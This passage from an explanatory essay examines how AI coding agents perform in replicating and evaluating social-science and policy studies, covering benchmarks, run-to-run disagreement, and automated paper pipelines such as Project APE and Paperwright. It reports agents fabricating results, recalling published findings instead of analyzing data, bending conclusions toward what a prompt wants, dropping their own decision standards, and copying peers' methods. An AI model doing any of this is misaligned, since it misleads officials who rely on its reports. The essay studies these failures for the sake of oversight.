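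When Straus counted every California county as having the policy from 2020, the estimate for the Democrats' vote share rose from 0.4 to 0.9 points. The difference is small given the standard errors. But the smaller standard errors in the middle columns are misleading, because many of the added observations provide no information about voting by mail. Hall told Grossmann that most research assistants would have missed the law too. He may be right, but an official would still have received an estimate that looked more precise than it was.

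This was also close to a best case for the agent because it had a finished design, public data, detailed instructions, and an author of the original paper to judge the result.

### Why a match is weak evidence

Two analyses can agree because both are right, because both make the same mistake, or because one was copied or recalled from the other. In the voting study, the two estimates that match most closely, 0.3 and 0.4, use the same outdated definition of the policy.

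How much a match should change an overseer's mind depends on how much likelier it is when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the overseer thinks a claim about job training has a 50% chance of being true. The code might rerun successfully for 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones, since a false claim can come from perfectly good code. After a successful rerun, the probability is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 53%

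Now suppose that a test on new data succeeds for 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A success raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. These rates are invented, but almost any realistic ones would rank the tests the same way. Even the test on new data loses much of its value if the new study repeats the original's selection bias, because a false claim would then usually pass too.

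Rerunning a paper's code is worth doing because it takes little effort and a failure can expose a serious problem. However, an overseer shouldn't treat a successful rerun as support for the paper's causal claim.

### Finding the studies that fail

An agent that checks research is useful mainly for the bad studies it catches, but it can have high overall accuracy and still catch few of them. Suppose 85 of every 100 studies are reproducible. An agent that approves everything is 85% accurate and finds none of the 15 failures. Another agent might catch 12 of the 15 and wrongly flag 17 of the reproducible studies. It is only 80% accurate, but it would be far more useful to a government, since people could review the 29 flagged studies and ignore most of the rest.

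*REPRO-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was the first large attempt to test this in social science. It used 112 papers that people had already checked, half of which had real problems in their code or findings. Agents graded each paper from 1 (the main findings can't be reproduced) to 4 (they reproduce fully). The best existing agent, using GPT-4o, gave the right grade 21.4% of the time, less than the 25% expected from random guessing. An agent that Hu and colleagues built reached 36.6%, still below the 42.9% it would have scored by giving every paper a 4.

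Those scores are now out of date, and Claude Opus 4.6's results on SocSci-Repro-Bench suggest that a current agent would at least get the code to run. It might still miss the errors. To catch a mislabeled treatment variable, an agent has to doubt code that runs without an error message and gives exactly the number in the paper. The ten impossible tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench don't test this, because they require an agent only to notice missing materials. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes research in which automated checkers with access to the logs found nearly all of the execution failures that researchers had planted, but fewer of the places where a paper and its code disagreed.

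## How results change with the run, the model and the prompt

Unlike an agent checking a published study, an agent evaluating a new law has no published number to match. An official who gives the agent the same data and question twice may get two different answers, and won't be able to tell from either report alone that they disagree.

Even a narrow task can produce different results from one run to the next. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave Codex (running GPT-5.5) the methods and results of a published paper without its code, and asked it to recompute 72 coefficients. Two of the five runs matched at least 95.8% of the published figures to three decimal places, and two others matched almost none. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) compared six models on repeated runs of the same analysis and also found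 that agents could reach different conclusions from the same data. Some models left out files, and some read the years differently.

People disagree in this way too, and researchers have measured by how much.

### How far human teams disagree

Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) had 29 teams use the same records to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams use the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, although only 8 of 72 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

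Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses about trading on a European futures market. They called the spread between the teams' estimates the non-standard error. Unlike a standard error, it reflects how much estimates vary between analysts who use the same data. Measured by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates, it was about as large as a typical standard error.

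Suppose 100 competent evaluators analyze the fictional job program. Each reports a standard error of $600, and the middle half of their estimates runs from $1,200 to $1,800. If the estimates follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about $440. Combining the standard error with this variation between evaluators gives √(600² + 440²), or about $740. The 95% interval around $1,500 is then roughly $0 to $3,000, compared with $300 to $2,700 using the standard error alone. This calculation is crude because it treats all 100 analyses as equally good, but a report by a single evaluator leaves out the variation between evaluators.

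### 150 agents with the same instructions

*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) repeated Menkveld's design with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent received every trade and price quote for a large American stock fund from 2015 to 2024. It had to estimate how six features of the market had changed, then write a report. The agents worked in isolation because some had read one another's reports in trial runs. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, while Menkveld's took roughly 27 years of human work.

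The agents disagreed most about trading volume. Ninety of them measured it in dollars and found that it had grown by about 6.1% a year, while the other 60 measured it in shares and found that it had fallen by about 4.6% a year. The fund's share price had roughly doubled over the period, so the dollar value of trading rose even though fewer shares changed hands. Neither group made a mistake, since the agents were asked only whether "daily trading volume" had changed.

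Agents that used the same measure produced very similar estimates. The instructions had defined the quoted spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and the agents also agreed closely about it. All 150 found that it had fallen, typically by about 6.2% a year. Much of the disagreement therefore arose because nobody had specified exactly what to estimate.

The same thing could easily happen with the job program. If training brings low-paid people into work, the trainees' average yearly earnings can rise while the average hourly wage of those with jobs falls. An official who asks whether the program "raised pay" could get either answer, and could prevent this by specifying yearly earnings or hourly wages.

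A clear definition doesn't remove all the disagreement. The instructions also defined the realized spread, which is roughly the profit a trader makes from the gap between buying and selling prices. The middle half of the estimates still ranged from 2.3% to 7.6% growth a year, partly because some agents counted every trade equally and others gave large trades more weight.

### Each model has its own habits

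To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one standard statistic, while all 50 Opus agents used another. Half of the Sonnet agents and 80% of the Opus agents measured volume in dollars. An official using Opus would therefore have had an 80% chance of reading that volume had grown, compared with 50% for an official using Sonnet. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* recommends using models from at least two companies, which makes sense if the choice of measure varies this much between models from one company.

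All 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend, but only 35% of Menkveld's human teams did. 58% of the human teams calculated relative changes from one period to the next, which no agent did. The comparison is loose because five of the six hypotheses were different and the agents were told to estimate an average change per year, which may have suggested a trend line. Still, it raises the possibility that many runs agree only because the model nearly always chooses the same method.

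In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave Breznau's data and hypothesis to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and to Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent did the analysis 20 times, and the researchers compared the results with those of 20 randomly drawn human teams. Claude Code estimated an average of 53 specifications per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 17 for the human teams.

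A single run of either agent covered a wider range of methods than a single human team, but 20 runs of the same agent were together less varied than 20 human teams. Half of the Claude Code runs used the same 13 countries as a well-known earlier study, compared with a quarter of the human teams. Only 10% of the runs included Eastern Europe, compared with 25% of the teams. Claude Code's main regression included both the number of immigrants already in a country and the number arriving, which none of the 342 human specifications did.

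An official choosing between one agent and one consultant may therefore get a broader set of checks from the agent, but running that agent 20 times won't produce as much variety as 20 independent teams would.

The agents reached conclusions close to those of the human teams. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 runs and Codex in 3, and most of the agents' estimates, like the human teams', were not significant. This is somewhat reassuring, but the agents could search the web and the human results are famous, so they may have known what the teams had found.

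### Agreement by imitation

Gao and Xiao also tested whether feedback would bring their 150 agents' estimates closer together. Each agent first received written comments from two AI reviewers and revised its report. It then read the five reports the reviewers had rated highest and could revise again. The table gives the width of the middle half of the estimates at each stage, in percentage points a year.

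| Question | First attempt | After AI review | After reading the top reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realized spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

The review had almost no effect on the spread of estimates. After reading the comments, 44% of the agents changed an estimate by more than half a percentage point, but they received different comments and moved in different directions. By contrast, the spread among Menkveld's human teams fell by 47% over four stages of feedback.

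Reading the top reports had a much larger effect. It reduced the variation in the agents' estimates by 98% for the quoted spread, 80% for price impact, 97% among agents that measured volume in dollars and 99% among those that measured it in shares.

For volume as a whole, however, the spread didn't change, because two of the top reports measured it in dollars, two in shares and one in number of trades. Of the 90 agents that started with dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that started with shares switched to dollars. It is hard to see what in the reports could have justified both moves. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were copying, and that their final estimates were more alike but no more correct.

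Four of the five top reports measured price impact the same way, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used the main alternative switched to that method. Copying it may have improved their work, but the two methods measure different things, and the top reports were chosen only by AI reviewers' ratings. If the reviewers shared a preference for one method, the agents would have converged on that method.

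Agreement is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the analyses are independent. Suppose an agent reaches the right verdict on a program 70% of the time, and an overseer starts out undecided about whether the program works. One "yes" raises the probability that it works to 70%. If five independent agents all answer yes, the probability is

0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 99%

If four of the five copied the first, the probability is still 70%. Agents that never see one another's work fall between these two cases, because runs of the same model share the same tendencies.

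### Telling the agent what to believe

An official who sponsored a law may say in the prompt that the law works. Two research groups tested whether stating a belief changes the model's analysis, and they reached different conclusions.

Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents that they were social scientists who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, then repeated the 40 runs. The average estimate barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs, up from 2, and Codex in 4, up from 3. These changes are small enough to be due to chance.

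In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a much larger effect. They gave Claude Code agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of two opposing beliefs about each of four questions, including the one on immigration. They told every agent to analyze the data rigorously. On immigration, the two groups' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points, compared with an earlier gap of 2.8 points between human researchers with opposing views.

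The agents also disagreed about data that the researchers had randomly scrambled to break any link between immigration and attitudes. The gap was smaller, at 0.8 points, but no real relationship could have produced it.

The beliefs influenced both what the agents tried and what they reported. Each agent fitted ten specifications at a time, looking at the results before choosing the next ten, until it had 100. It then picked one to report. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap grew as they chose further specifications, and grew again when they picked a result. For example, when early regressions showed a negative effect of immigration, an agent with anti-immigration views treated it as consistent evidence, while an agent with pro-immigration views attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them.

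Adding those controls is reasonable, but only the agent for which the first result was unwelcome added them at that point. Each reported analysis looked sound on its own. An AI reviewer running GPT-5.4 found no major error in 137 of the 160, and the results above come only from those. In a sample of 40, a majority of human reviewers approved 31. But the reviewers saw a summary of the final specification, not the other 99.

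The two studies' results probably differ because they measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, while Miao and colleagues looked at the one the agent chose to report. A belief could affect that choice even if it left the average almost unchanged. Miao's agents also had to search through 100 specifications while seeing the results, which gave the belief many chances to affect what they reported. The studies also used different models, although Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with Codex running GPT-5.4.

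### Asking the agent for a result

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the agents to favor results that fit the hypothesis, like the confirmatory prompt they used in SocSci-Repro-Bench. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Its estimates changed far less. The share that were negative and significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be due to chance. Codex supported the hypothesis in 5 runs, up from 3.

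Claude Code's verdicts seem to have changed mainly because it dropped its own rules for reaching them. Without the prompt, some of its plans set a demanding standard, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant, and half of its conclusions quoted a rule from the plan. Only 2 of 20 did so with the prompt. Twelve of the plans written with the prompt set no standard for a verdict, and at least ten of those runs ended in support. An official who read only the summary would have been misled, even though the tables were much the same as without the prompt.

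Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, compared hints with open encouragement on a much larger scale. They used the soccer records, a trial of AI coding tools, and American election surveys. Unlike Gao and Xiao, they fixed the estimand in advance. Four models carried out 4,946 runs, with one of five personas added to the prompt to describe the analyst's outlook. The personas described a neutral analyst, one who considered the hypothesis implausible, one who considered it plausible, and two who looked for supporting results. One of these last two was explicitly encouraged to search widely for them.

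Runs with the persona that searched hardest supported the hypothesis more often than runs with the most skeptical persona, by 34 percentage points in the election surveys and 66 in the coding trial. The difference between the two personas that merely held opposite expectations was modest.

Bertran and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit every run. It read the full record of the agent's work, including the code, and checked whether the reported numbers matched the code's output. The audit was necessary because in pilot runs some agents had invented their results, and others had recalled the published findings instead of analyzing the data. The audit passed 3,303 runs, about two-thirds. The table shows the share it rejected.

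| Model, tested by March 2026 | Neutral persona | Persona that searched hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 48% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 84% |
| All four | 23% | 57% |

The audit removed many of the worst searches, which narrowed but did not close the gap between personas. It probably caught more than Miao's reviewers could because it included how each agent had reached its result, although some of Bertran's personas also searched more blatantly. The 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is somewhat suspect because the auditor was the same model and may have judged its own usual methods acceptable.

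According to Miao and colleagues, two earlier studies found that directional wording had modest effects, while explicit prompting could inflate estimates. The studies are by Bertran and colleagues and by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (*Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*). An agent's restraint under an ordinary prompt therefore doesn't show what it would do for a user determined to get a particular answer.

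### Are better models harder to sway?

Allen and Peterson (2026) found in *Intelligence Without Integrity* that the models that analyze data best were the easiest to influence. They simulated prices at 50 hospitals, some of which merged. The mergers raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and had no effect in three others. Because the data were simulated, they knew the right answer, which the researchers in the immigration studies could not know.

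Fourteen models analyzed these data and a copy relabeled as sales in retail stores, giving 2,160 responses. Some prompts asked only for the effect. Others said that the user wanted to show that prices had risen, or that they had not. The models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt often changed their estimates most when the user wanted to find no increase. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects in that case. Newer models tended to be more accurate and also more influenced by what the user wanted to show.

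Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can think of more ways to analyze the data also has more ways to reach the answer the user wants. That is plausible, but their evidence is weakened by counting every conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. A model might estimate a rise of 1.8% under both prompts but call it significant under only one, and it would then appear to have cut its estimate to zero under the other. Some of the shift may therefore be in the models' conclusions rather than their estimates, as it was for Claude Code in the immigration study.

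Fourteen models are also too few to establish a general rule, and all of them now have successors. Alizadeh and colleagues found that their confirmatory prompt hardly affected Codex running the newer GPT-5.5. An official is safer asking what a law did to prices than asking for evidence that it lowered them. The published report should include the prompt so that readers can see which question the official asked.

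### The cost of choosing the result

Choosing which result to publish can mislead readers even if an agent does every analysis properly. How much it misleads them depends on how many policies work, how often a test detects the ones that do, and how many results there are to choose from.

Suppose that 30% of the policies a government evaluates have an effect. Each test has 60% power, meaning that it finds a significant effect for 60% of the policies that have one. It also finds a false effect for 5% of the policies that do nothing. If the evaluator runs one test per policy and reports the result, the share of significant findings that are true is

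0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.215 = 84%

Now suppose the evaluator tries five independent specifications for each policy and reports any significant result. The chance of finding at least one for a policy that works is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. For a policy that does nothing, it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The share of findings that are true falls to

0.3 × 0.99 / (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.226) = 65%

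The table extends the calculation to 1,000 policies, of which 300 work.

| Specifications tried per policy | True findings | False findings | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 35 | 84% |
| 5 | 297 | 158 | 65% |
| 20 | 300 | 449 | 40% |
| 100 | 300 | 696 | 30% |

With 100 specifications, nearly every policy produces a significant result, so a significant result gives readers no new information. Each of Miao's agents fitted 100 specifications in about 15 minutes for about $1.68.

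Real specifications are not independent, because they use the same data and often share most of their variables. If five versions of one regression give nearly the same answer, picking among them does little harm. For five specifications, the true figure will usually lie between 65% and 84%. The table also assumes that the evaluator accepts an effect in either direction. A minister who wants only good news would publish fewer false findings, but would also hide any evidence that a policy did harm.

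Hiding the search is a bigger problem than the search itself. An evaluator who discloses all five specifications can test each one at a stricter significance level, such as 1%. If the policy has no effect, the chance of at least one false finding is then about 5%, the same as for a single test at the usual 5% level. Committing to one specification in advance also limits false findings. But a reader who sees one result, and doesn't know how many specifications were tried, can't tell how strict a standard to apply.

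A general assurance that a result is "robust" is a poor substitute for a full list of the choices behind it. Five of the ten management papers that Gao and Xiao examined with agents claimed their results were robust, but their own data didn't support the claim. The published text largely left out the choices most capable of overturning a conclusion.

### Placing one result among many

Miao and colleagues propose reporting an m-value to show how unusual a result is. The m-value is the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. Suppose agents carry out 200 sound analyses of the job program and only six find an effect of $2,400 or more. A reported effect of $2,400 then has an m-value of 3%, and the evaluator should explain why it comes from the edge of the range.

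When Miao and colleagues applied this to the human teams' immigration study, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell among the most extreme 5%. If the teams had in effect drawn their analyses at random from the same range as the agents, only about 5% would have fallen there. This could mean that some teams selected striking results, or that people use sound methods that agents rarely try, as Menkveld's teams did when they calculated relative changes.

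The list of plausible analyses may change from one run to the next. In their study of 324 finance papers, Gao and Xiao had agents draw up the list only once per paper and had a single agent rate the options. They say they don't know how much the list or the ratings would change if other agents repeated the work.

An unusual result can also be the right one. Suppose 95 of 100 agents ran the two-way fixed effects regression on the earlier two-state example and got −0.5, while the other five avoided the forbidden comparison and got the correct answer, a rise of 1. The correct answer would have an m-value of only 5%.

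## Complete policy evaluations written by AI

Some systems now do every step of an evaluation in a single run. They take a topic, or find one, and produce a long paper with tables, references and code. Such a paper can contain any of the errors described so far, and most readers will see only the analysis that the agent reported, not any others it ran.

### Project APE

Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) is an experiment by the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab. As of April 2026, a paper went through six steps, according to the lab's *Project APE*.

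1. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, proposed research questions, and other models ranked them.
2. It downloaded data from public sources. If it couldn't get the data it needed, it was supposed to switch to another question and never invent any.
3. It wrote and ran the analysis in R.
4. It drafted the paper.
5. Other models reviewed the methods, any economic theory, the graphs and the prose, then wrote referee reports like those of a journal. Claude Code revised the draft in response.
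6. The paper entered a tournament against published economics papers.

Eleven outside models from seven companies did the ranking, reviewing and judging, so that no model evaluated its own work. Automated checks also screened for fabricated data and for results that could not be reproduced. Papers that failed these checks received extra losses in the tournament.

Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) lists seven questions that the user answers before the agent starts each paper, including which policy area to study and which identification method to use. When the user picks the method, the finished paper is weaker evidence that the agent can choose a research design.

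On February 12, 2026, the project had 264 papers, which had won 3.5% of their matches against published ones. The rate was between 4.7% and 7.6% by March 2, according to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a digest of Scott Cunningham's blog. By April 13 there were 1,000 papers, and Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, reports average Elo ratings of 1263 for the AI papers and 1743 for 41 human ones. Elo ratings come from chess. On the standard scale, a paper rated 480 points below its opponent has this chance of winning:

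1 / (1 + 10^(480/400)) = 6%

It is hard to tell whether the papers improved between February and April, because the judge also changed, from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

### What the tournament measures

The judge reads two papers without being told which is AI-generated and picks the better one. It judges each pair twice, once in each order, in case it favors whichever paper comes first. The lab then updates each paper's estimated quality, μ, and the uncertainty about it, σ, and ranks the papers by μ − 3σ. A paper with μ = 25 and σ = 5 has a score of 10. If more matches leave μ unchanged but reduce σ to 2, its score rises to 19.

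The judge is instructed to reward credible identification, even when the result is null, and honesty about limitations, and to penalize failed placebo tests and missing robustness checks. It is also instructed to reward new questions that challenge conventional wisdom, a criterion that matters to journals but very little to officials. A sound estimate of how one state's job program affected earnings might lose to a published paper only because its question is ordinary.

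A paper can win even if its estimate is wrong, because it can read well despite a mistake in its code. Zampa also points out that the judge may have been trained on the published papers, which would weaken the blinding.

The results also depend heavily on which human work the AI papers are compared with. Articles from top journals are a very high standard, and Zampa suggests adding unpublished and rejected human papers. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) reports on a study by Serafin Grundl in which economists and AI agents did the same assigned task. Model reviewers ranked all three AI systems (Codex with GPT-5.4, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Code with Opus 4.6) above the humans. This doesn't conflict with the comparison to journal articles, because Grundl's economists hadn't chosen their best idea or revised it for years.

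The share of papers with an error large enough to change the conclusion would be more useful to an overseer than a win rate. Outsiders could try to estimate that share from the project's public archive, which SourcePulse's *ape-papers* describes as holding each paper's code, data and a research plan timestamped before the analysis. Zampa notes that the lab also releases its failures. The catalog entry *Project APE* (2026) records the lab's disclaimer that nobody should use the papers for evidence-based policy making.

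### What economists make of the papers

Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI One-Shot Papers*, counted the research designs of 592 APE papers in March. By their own description, 64.2% used difference-in-differences or event studies and 20% used regression discontinuity. Only about 35% of recent working papers in comparable fields of economics even mention difference-in-differences. Goldsmith-Pinkham worries that difference-in-differences is the easiest design to run mechanically but takes a lot of judgment to do well.

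Cunningham (2026) is more favorable in *Claude Code 45*, writing that the papers report their findings cautiously and honestly and come with code that others can rerun. Cunningham places the process that produced them somewhat above the middle of the range of human researchers. This assessment is a general impression of the collection rather than a check of particular estimates.

Cunningham closely checked one automated paper because it was his own. He writes in *Claude Code 29* that Claude Code picked the topic, the effect of legalizing marijuana on labor markets, then collected official data and wrote the paper in about three and a half hours while he watched Netflix. He then found a mistake in how the code averaged the effects in Sun and Abraham's estimator. He credits twenty years of experience for noticing the mistake, which most officials would have missed.

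### Looking for specification search

In March 2026, Cunningham extracted all 651 papers then in the APE collection and sent them to GPT-4o to classify, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*. One aim was to see whether the agents had searched for significant results. If they had, estimates would bunch just past two standard errors from zero, as Brodeur and colleagues found in research by humans.

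Cunningham divided each published coefficient by its standard error to get a t-statistic, found a spike at exactly 2, and reported that the agents seemed to be p-hacking. He retracted the claim three days later because rounding had created the spike. If a table shows a coefficient of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, their ratio is 2. But before rounding, the coefficient could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025 and the standard error anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so the true ratio lies between 1 and 5. Small rounded numbers often produce ratios of exactly 2, whatever the agent did. After Cunningham dropped those cases, his bunching ratio fell from 1.52 to 1.02, where 1 means no bunching.

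These papers show no sign of the most familiar kind of p-hacking. But the test can detect only searches for significant results, and an agent that searched for a large effect, or for no effect, might not leave a spike in test statistics at 2.

A later experiment by Cunningham shows how that could happen. He gave 300 Claude Code agents the same data on American states and asked each to estimate how minimum wages affected employment. Some read a summary of four papers that found job losses, others read a summary of four papers that found no effect, and the rest read neither. He told half the agents to use only Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator. Among these, the spread of estimates was about the same in all three groups, though the average was somewhat lower in the group that had read about job losses.

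The other half could also choose two-way fixed effects. Agents that had read about job losses chose it about 24 percentage points more often than the others, and their estimates were more negative on average. Cunningham attributes most of the difference in estimates to two other choices. These agents used longer periods that spanned increases in the federal minimum wage, and they measured the size of each increase, not just whether one had happened. The newer estimator can't easily span a federal increase, because few or no states are left without an increase for comparison. Cunningham doesn't know why the agents made these choices. Each could be defended in a paper, but together they changed which effect the agents were estimating.

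The finished papers wouldn't reveal this, but *Claude Code 50* explains that Claude Code logs its reasoning and the work it abandons. In the logs from the minimum-wage experiment, Cunningham found agents dropping specifications that contradicted the summary they had read. An official who commissions a paper should ask for the log along with the code.

### Do agents do better on familiar subjects?

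Zampa tested whether APE's papers scored higher when they were on well-studied subjects. A language model converted the abstract of each paper, and of about 1.67 million other economics papers, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Zampa then measured how crowded the area around each abstract was:

support = (1/100) × Σ exp((s − 1)/τ)

The sum covers the 100 most similar abstracts, and s is the similarity of each, which is 1 when the meaning is identical. τ determines how quickly the weight falls as similarity falls. With τ = 0.1, an abstract with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.37 to the sum, and one with a similarity of 0.7 adds 0.05.

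Among 928 AI papers, those with one standard deviation more support had Elo ratings 45 points higher on average (95% interval 7 to 83), after adjusting for how many matches each paper had played and how many were against other AI papers. A 45-point increase would raise an average AI paper's chance of beating an average human paper from about 6% to 7.6%. Familiar subjects seem to help, but they close less than a tenth of the rating gap between AI and human papers.

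For the 41 human papers, the figure was 11 points, with an interval from −34 to 56. Zampa interprets the contrast as a sign that the agents write better papers on familiar subjects, since a judge biased toward those subjects should have favored the human papers on them too. The evidence is weak because the human interval includes 45, so the two groups could have the same relationship. In a direct test, the difference between the groups was significant for the ranking by μ − 3σ but not for Elo ratings. Zampa calls the interpretation suggestive and wants human judges to check it.

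If the pattern is real, it is inconvenient for governments, because the programs that most need evaluation are often the ones nobody has studied, where an agent would have the least to draw on.

### Paperwright

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, built a similar system, Paperwright, in August 2026. According to *AI-Generated Economics Papers* (Furman 2026), a user types a topic, often in a single line, and nobody intervenes after that. Anthropic's Claude chooses a question, reads earlier studies, gathers the data and writes an analysis plan, which the system timestamps before any results exist. Claude then runs the analysis and writes the paper. Simulated referees review the paper blind. The system also checks every number, quotation and citation against its source, and it won't release a paper that contains a number it can't trace.

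In the podcast episode *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026), Furman describes asking an AI, in one sentence, how Britain's minimum wage increase had affected jobs, incomes and poverty. The AI wrote a 90-page paper in three hours, while he taught a class and had lunch.

Furman has published five papers, with a warning that nobody has verified or edited them and that they don't represent his views. One, on who buys new US government debt, followed a fixed plan that included a test based on surprises in the Treasury's announcements. The paper reports that the test failed because the Treasury signals its intentions so clearly that the announcements contain little news. Without a fixed plan, an agent could have dropped the test and never mentioned it.

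The check on numbers should catch an invented figure or a copying error, but the job program's naive estimate of −$3,000 would pass.

### Data centers and electricity prices

In a paper dated October 2, 2026, Claude examined whether a county's electricity prices rise after its first data center opens. Many Americans worry that they do, so an official could easily want to cite the paper.

The paper covers 182 counties that got their first data center between 2001 and 2024. Claude found the dates in air-pollution permits, because data centers need a permit to run their backup diesel generators. It calculated county electricity prices from the reports that utilities file with the federal government. Over the six years after an opening, residential prices fell by an estimated 0.4% relative to the comparison counties (−0.4 log points, with a standard error of 0.7). The 95% interval runs from roughly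 −1.8% to +1.0%.

For a household that spends $1,800 a year on electricity, that is between $32 less and $18 more. The paper also gives a wider "robust set" of about −5 to +4.5 log points, or between $88 less and $83 more, presumably to allow for some departure from parallel trends. This wider range is safer to quote, and it doesn't rule out an increase that a poor household would notice.

Average industrial electricity prices fell in counties where the data center was large. According to the abstract, this happened because the mix of buyers changed. For example, if a county's factories use 100 units at 8 cents each and a new data center uses another 100 at 6 cents, the average industrial price falls from 8 to 7 cents even though no factory pays less. A headline saying that data centers cut industrial prices would be misleading.

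Furman's page reprints the request that produced this paper, a long paragraph that specifies the question, the price data, the use of generator permits, the comparison with counties that don't yet have a data center, and the estimators of Sun and Abraham and of Callaway and Sant'Anna. It also requires an economic model with at least three propositions. The paper is therefore good evidence that Claude can carry out a detailed plan, but it shows much less about whether Claude could have designed the study.

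### What a reader can check

Furman published the paper with its process memo, all the scripts and a record of where the data came from. A reader with some training can rerun the scripts, compare the tables with the text, look up a few permits, and see whether the estimates change with other comparison counties. These checks would not settle whether the comparison counties show what would have happened without the data centers. To judge that, a reader would need to examine at least four assumptions.

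The first is parallel trends. Companies probably prefer to build where they expect power to stay cheap. If prices in the chosen counties would have fallen by 2% relative to the others anyway, an estimate of −0.4% means the true effect was an increase of about 1.6%.

A more serious concern is that data centers may also have raised prices in the comparison counties. A utility often serves several counties and may spread its costs across all of them. Suppose a data center leads a utility to raise everyone's prices by 3%, and half of the comparison counties buy from that utility. Prices in the comparison group then rise by 1.5% on average, so the estimated effect is 1.5% instead of 3%. If all of the comparison counties used that utility, the estimate would be zero. Claude built the county prices from utility records, so two counties served only by the same utility always have the same price.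 The simulated referees seem to have noticed the problem, since the abstract lists a main estimate at the utility level among the unfinished items. Until someone produces that estimate, the small effect is weak evidence that households aren't paying for data centers.

The dates may also be wrong. A company can get a generator permit well before it draws much power, so some of the years counted as "after" may come before any real effect.

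Finally, the paper estimates the effect of a county's first data center, averaged over small and large ones. A minister deciding on a huge new facility, or on a county's tenth, needs a different estimate. According to the abstract, public records don't include how much power each facility uses, so the paper can't estimate the effect per megawatt.

An expert on electricity regulation could probably say within an hour how much the shared utilities matter, but finding that expert may now take longer than writing the paper.

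### Is a weak evaluation better than none?

These systems could be useful because governments never rigorously evaluate the vast majority of their policies. APE is meant to fill that gap, and even a rough evaluation could help a city that would never hire an economist.

The case against AI-written evaluations is that, as Cunningham argues, papers have become much easier to produce than to check. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 researchers in February and March, found that 20% used coding agents and that those who did posted more working papers, though this may be because productive researchers adopt new tools sooner. In finance, Mihail Velikov and Robert Novy-Marx showed that AI could mass-produce papers. Penn State's *AI can mass produce finance research papers indistinguishable human work* describes how their project grew out of a search through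 more than 30,000 possible predictors of stock returns. If none of 30,000 predictors worked, about 1,500 would still pass a test at the 5% level, and a model could write a plausible paper about each.

Scott Wallsten, who interviewed Furman, asks how anyone will decide what to believe if every side in a debate can produce competent-looking studies overnight. Cunningham's results with minimum-wage agents suggest that each side might get favorable results without cheating, by supplying its four favorite papers as background and letting the agent choose the method.

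Whether cheap evaluations help depends on how accurate they are and how a government uses them. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 programs are worth their cost. A government that keeps all 1,000 without evaluating them makes the right decision on 600. If it instead follows evaluations that are right 55% of the time, it makes the right decision on only 550, so it would have done better to ignore them. If the evaluations are right 80% of the time, it makes the right decision on 800.

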